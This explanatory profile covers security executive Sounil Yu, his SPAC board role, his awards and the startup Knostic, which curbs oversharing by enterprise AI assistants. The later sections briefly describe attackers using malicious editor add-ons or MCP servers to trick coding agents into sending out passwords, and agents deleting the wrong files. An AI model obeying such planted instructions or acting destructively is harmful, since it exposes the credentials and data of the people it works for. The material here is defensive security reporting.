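Strategic Cyber Ventures, a Washington investment firm that Yu advised, launched SCVX in January 2020 and raised $230 million. SearchSecurity reported that SCVX planned to buy a security company worth between $600 million and $1.5 billion and add smaller ones to it. Yu served on the SCVX board with directors including Dan Coats, a former US Director of National Intelligence, and the CISO of the bank BNY Mellon.

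SCVX never bought a security company. It agreed to merge with Bright Machines, which automates factories, but the two called off the deal in December 2021. The following month SCVX extended its merger deadline by six months, and shareholders took back about $192 million, more than four-fifths of what SCVX had raised. Talks with a second company ended by March 2022, according to SPACInsider. In July, SCVX (2022) announced that it would pay the remaining public shareholders about $10.03 a share and close. Yu's part in any of these decisions is not public.

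### Awards

Yu's four main honours are:

- **2020:** Most Influential People in Security, from Security Magazine.
- **2021:** Influencer of the Year at the SC Awards, from SC Media.
- **2022:** Lifetime Achievement Award, from the SANS Institute.
- **2023:** induction into the Cyber Security Hall of Fame.

The first two came from trade publications. SC Media supported its choice with praise for the matrix from security executives, including Ryan Naraine of Intel, who called it a "must-have playbook". That is good evidence that the matrix was well known by 2021.

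The SANS award has two winners in each category, one chosen by the "community", apparently in a public vote, and one by a committee. According to the SANS Institute, the committee chose Yu and the community chose Lesley Carhart, a specialist in industrial equipment security. The committee was not entirely independent of the industry it was judging, since it gave another of that year's awards to a SANS employee.

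According to JupiterOne, Cyber Defense Magazine named Yu one of its top ten CISOs of 2021. He had become JupiterOne's CISO only that April.

The Cyber Security Hall of Fame inducted Yu on 16 November 2023, along with nine other people and the trade association CompTIA, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *2023 Cyber Security Hall of Fame*. Security companies and other organisations submit nominations, and a committee of at least 30 people, appointed by the chairman, reviews them, according to the Hall's *Selection Process*. In 2019 the Hall invited nominations from the public and considered technology, policy, public awareness, education and business, according to CERIAS's *Cyber Security Hall of Fame 2019 Inductees* (2019).

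The criteria then changed in a way that suited Yu, who had built his matrix on the NIST framework. From 2022 the Hall planned to focus on inventors and technologies that fit the framework's categories, according to the Cyber Security Hall of Fame's *About Us*. The awards dinner depended on industry money. CompTIA and Tony Sager, another 2023 honouree, paid for tables, which is common at such events and doesn't show that anyone bought a place in the Hall. Neither JupiterOne nor Knostic was a listed sponsor.

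## How did Knostic begin, and what is Yu's part in it?

Yu and Gadi Evron founded Knostic in the autumn of 2023 to stop workplace AI assistants from revealing information to employees who shouldn't have it. Evron became chief executive and Yu chief technology officer (CTO). Yu had spent years evaluating startups, first for Bank of America and then for an investor.

### Gadi Evron and the founding date

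Evron had already founded one security company, Cymmetria, which specialised in decoys for intruders. Some of Yu's patents from the bank also cover decoys. Cymmetria raised $12 million before another company acquired it, according to Founder Lodge's *Knostic*, which reprints a profile that Evron appears to have written himself. Evron also led PwC's Cyber Security Center and served as CISO of Israel's National Digital Authority, according to Knostic's *Leadership Team*.

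In the spring of 2023, Evron was CISO-in-residence at the venture firm Team8, the same unusual job Yu had held at YL Ventures. In *A CISOs Guide*, Evron (2023) listed the questions CISOs were asking about ChatGPT and similar tools, including how to protect company information when employees use them. He concluded that companies could manage the risks.

Yu and Evron almost certainly worked together on the Art into Science conference before they founded Knostic. Evron founded the conference and Yu chaired its philosophy track, according to a National Security Institute biography that doesn't mention Knostic and is probably older than the company. The conference is free, and its organisers want security people to share their methods more systematically, according to ACoD's *Art Into Science*. There is no public account of how closely the two worked together there. In an April 2024 interview,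 CTech's *Knostic raises $3.3 million for enterprise GenAI access control*, the company said they had "worked together for over a decade", which would go back to Yu's early days at Bank of America.

Knostic gives 2023 as its founding year, and other sources narrow this to the autumn but disagree on the month. Startupim's company profile, *Knostic*, gives September. The Org dates Yu's job from October. Evron wrote in an April 2024 blog post, *Knostic is RSA Conference Launch Pad Finalist*, that the company had "started five months ago", which points to November. All three could be right if the founders agreed on the idea, registered the company and began full-time work at different times.

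### The oversharing problem

Workplace assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Glean search a company's documents, messages and calendars and write answers from what they find. They can generally use anything the person asking has permission to open, which in many companies is far more than that person has ever looked at.

Suppose someone in marketing asks the assistant how large the managers' bonuses will be. Years ago, a colleague in human resources saved a payroll spreadsheet in a folder open to the whole company, and nobody noticed because nobody in marketing had a reason to look there. The assistant finds the spreadsheet in seconds and replies with names and amounts. The answer breaks no rule, since the employee could have opened the file all along. Evron gave CTech the same example of a misfiled payroll spreadsheet, and another of a sensitive comment left in a presentation template.

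The same employee might ask whether the company is planning a merger. The merger documents are properly locked, but the assistant can still read meeting schedules and budget updates, which together may reveal the plan. *AI Discretion*, an article by Milovanovic on Knostic's blog, based largely on a podcast that Yu recorded in March 2025, gives a similar example about layoffs. Regular meetings with human resources, smaller equipment orders and a revised floor plan are each harmless. A patient employee could always have put them together, but few would have bothered, whereas an assistant does it on request. The assistant may also guess wrong, and a false answer about layoffs could do as much damage as a true one.

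Milovanovic reports Yu's claim that 70 per cent of large companies stall in rolling out Copilot and other AI tools because of oversharing, but gives no source for the number. The figure is best read as a sales claim. The underlying worry about oversharing is easier to believe, because folders with the wrong permissions are common in large offices.

### Knostic's remedy

Need-to-know is the rule that a person gets only the information their work requires. Knostic's software is meant to apply that rule to the assistant's answers. The steps below come from the company's descriptions and from press reports based on them.

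1. **Learn what each role needs.** The software analyses job descriptions and existing permissions and works out a need-to-know level for each role. It also uses test questions, such as whether an HR coordinator should have access to the product roadmap.
2. **Test the assistant.** The software copies the access of different kinds of employee and asks hundreds of questions as if it were them. One example on Knostic's website is a request to summarise sensitive contracts with a supplier.
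3. **Trace and repair.** It follows each improper answer back to the folder or chat channel that supplied it, then proposes a fix, such as a new sensitivity label or a review of who has access.
4. **Limit the answer.** When the employee uses the real assistant, a filter removes or rewrites whatever goes beyond the role.
5. **Keep watching.** The software repeats the tests, because people change jobs and permissions drift. It should also notice an employee who asks a string of indirect questions about a forbidden subject, which Yu calls "dancing around".

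The third step takes care of the payroll spreadsheet, since somebody can move or lock it. It does little about the merger, because no single file is the problem. The company depends on the filter for that. In SiliconANGLE's *Knostic raises $11M to strengthen enterprise AI security with need-to-know access controls* (2025), Yu contrasted the filter with ordinary access controls, which he said can only allow or deny, while a need-to-know policy lets the software reshape an answer to suit the person's work. For example, a project manager who asks why a supplier's contract is on hold might learn that it is under review, but not that the company is about to buy the supplier.

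Each part of this is difficult. Existing permissions are a poor guide to what people need, because loose permissions are part of the problem. Job descriptions are often out of date, so someone at the company still has to check the results. The filter has to recognise that a remark about next year's budget hints at a merger, which is hard without information that the merger is secret. If the assistant discusses imaginary mergers but refuses to discuss a real one, the employee can infer from the refusal that the merger is real.

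### Would better file permissions be enough?

A company could try to avoid all this by fixing its file permissions. If employees can open only what they need, an assistant that follows those permissions can reveal much less. Naren Ramakrishnan, an engineering professor at Virginia Tech, came close to this view while speaking in favour of products like Knostic's. In Virginia Business' *Knostic raises $16m to secure generative AI data* (2025), he compared access controls to the key a person needs before taking a file from an office shelf, though file permissions already work that way.

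Yu replies first that permissions protect files but don't prevent inference. The merger in the example is not in any file that the employee can open. He also argues that locking up more data makes the assistant less useful. The notes to Security You Should Know's *Stopping AI Oversharing with Knostic* (2025), a podcast episode that Knostic sponsored, call this "undersharing", meaning that employees don't get information that would help them.

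He illustrates the point with a pyramid common in information science. From bottom to top, its layers are data (raw facts), information (data with labels and context), knowledge (connected pieces of information) and wisdom (good judgement). File permissions and labels such as "confidential" work on the bottom two layers, and if a company restricts those, the assistant has less to build knowledge from. Yu would rather let the assistant read widely but control what it tells each person. The last post in a 2024 series on Knostic's blog, most of it by Yu, combined the pyramid with his Cyber Defense Matrix.

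The slogan in a SANS webcast was that security teams should stop being the "department of NO" and become the "department of KNOW". He made a similar point to CTech, comparing AI to a racing car's engine, data to its fuel, and Knostic to the brakes, without which nobody would want to drive fast.

This reply is good for the merger but weak for the payroll spreadsheet. Knostic's April 2025 explanation of the risk mentioned "improperly secured sensitive files", and many of the repairs its software proposes are changes to permissions and labels. Customers are therefore buying better file permissions along with the filter. Knostic doesn't seem to have published how many of the leaks it finds come from loose permissions and how many from inference.

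Yu's preference for letting the assistant read widely also carries a risk. Milovanovic writes that with good controls on output, companies can trust AI "with full data access". But if the output filter fails, an employee may be able to see anything the assistant has read, whereas an assistant restricted to files the employee can already open would expose nothing new. The filter therefore makes more sense as an addition to decent permissions than as a reason to relax them.

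### Money and recognition

In April 2024, Knostic announced that it had raised its first $3.3 million from Shield Capital, Pitango First, DNX Ventures, Seedcamp and several individuals. Evron said that two customers were testing the product at the time and ten large companies were helping to shape it. He also reported a sales pipeline of more than $20 million in deals the company hoped to close. Knostic does not appear to have published its revenue.

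In 2024, Knostic won the Launch Pad competition at the RSA Conference. That August it also won the Startup Spotlight at Black Hat, another large security conference, where Yu gave the pitch. According to Knostic, no other startup has won both. It also calls itself the first company in the world to provide need-to-know controls for LLMs. Cankurt's product review *Knostic*, updated in July 2026, treated that claim as marketing that nobody has independently verified. The company told CTech that none of the 300 executives it had spoken to knew of a similar product, though some of the largest companies were trying to build one for themselves.

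In March 2025 Knostic raised another $11 million, led by the Portuguese firm Bright Pixel Capital. SiliconANGLE called this a Series A round, usually a startup's first large investment, while SecurityWeek's *Knostic Secures $11 Million to Rein in Enterprise AI Data Leakage, Oversharing* called it seed-stage, which is earlier. The investors included Silicon Valley CISO Investments, a group of security executives. Their investment is mildly encouraging because such executives are Knostic's intended customers.

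Knostic received a further $5 million in April, when it became one of ten finalists in the RSA Conference's Innovation Sandbox contest. Forrester's *RSAC Conference 2025* (2025) explains that Crosspoint Capital Partners, the conference's owner, invested the same sum in each finalist. The investment was a simple agreement for future equity (SAFE), under which the investor pays now and receives shares at the next funding round. It brought Knostic's total funding to $19.3 million. In June, Virginia Business reported that the company had about 30 employees.

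CB Insights (2026), a market research company, put Knostic on its list of the 100 most promising private AI companies on 12 May 2026. It chose the companies using data on funding, partnerships, staff and investors, its own scores, and briefings from the startups. A place on the list reflects a judgement about a company's prospects and is weak evidence of how well its software catches leaks.

Knostic does not appear to have announced a sale or another funding round since April 2025.

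### From assistants to agents

AI coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code edit files, run commands and connect to other systems, often with access to a developer's passwords. An agent might delete the wrong files. An attacker might also trick it into sending passwords out of the company, perhaps through a malicious add-on for the developer's code editor or through an MCP server, a connector that lets an AI model use other software.

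Knostic shifted its focus towards these risks during 2025. Its blog had mostly been about Copilot, Glean and access to company data, but in July the company published research on finding MCP servers across the internet, and by the autumn it was writing regularly about malicious add-ons. By December it was promoting Kirin, a product for protecting coding assistants. Imri Goldberg, who writes much of the blog, argued in a Knostic post that the next wave of incidents would start in developers' tools.

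The shift continued in March 2026, when Evron announced that Knostic was releasing OpenAnt, its tool for finding software flaws with an LLM, as open source. In June the company tracked SaassyCode, a campaign of malicious add-ons for the code editor VS Code. By its count, the campaign grew from two add-ons to nineteen, and five more soon followed, with over 32,000 installations in all. Also in June, another Knostic product, AgentMesh, joined a programme at VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files.

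The company's description of itself in the CB Insights announcement covers only agents, not oversharing. But the older product seems to have continued, since Cankurt's review two months later still covered oversharing in Copilot, Glean and Google's Gemini.

Yu's role in this change is hard to judge. As CTO, he presented the company's webinar on coding assistants, add-ons and MCP servers, which Knostic wrote up in November 2025. His AI Defense Matrix also covers agents. But his last post on the company blog is from October 2024, and Goldberg, Evron and Tamir Isaschar wrote nearly all the research posts about agents and add-ons. This doesn't establish who directs the research, since a CTO may do a lot of work that never appears on a blog.

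### Yu's titles and "AI safety"

Yu has had three titles at Knostic. He was CTO from the start and still had that title in November 2025. On 2 December 2025 he spoke at Black Hat's Middle East conference as Chief AI Safety Officer. A biography for Cybertech Global Tel Aviv uses both titles, with CTO in the heading and Chief AI Safety Officer in the text. His RSA Conference biography, undated but probably newer, calls him Chief AI Officer. Knostic does not seem to have announced either change, so it is unclear whether his duties changed too.

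Yu also does not seem to have defined "AI safety" as it appears in his title. His closest statement is a remark to Virginia Business that Knostic "helps ensure that LLMs can exercise discretion". He was talking about company secrets, a much narrower concern than the danger that powerful systems might escape human control, which is what some researchers mean by "AI safety". His public interests extend somewhat beyond the product. At the December conference he discussed where an AI system stops being helpful and becomes too personal, and in Resilient Cyber's *The Intersection of AI and Need-to-Know* he and the host compared America's reliance on guidance for AI with the European Union's binding rules.

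Goldberg's post, published two weeks after the December conference, helps explain the title "Chief AI Safety Officer". It defines a safety problem as one where an AI system works exactly as its makers intended and still does harm, and a security problem as one where an attacker pushes the system off course. By this definition, oversharing is a safety problem, because the assistant is doing what it was built to do, while a malicious add-on that steals passwords is a security problem. The title therefore suits the product that Yu helped to launch better than the newer work on malicious add-ons. Goldberg describes a chief AI officer as an executive who coordinates AI work across security, safety, privacy and product development, which would cover both.
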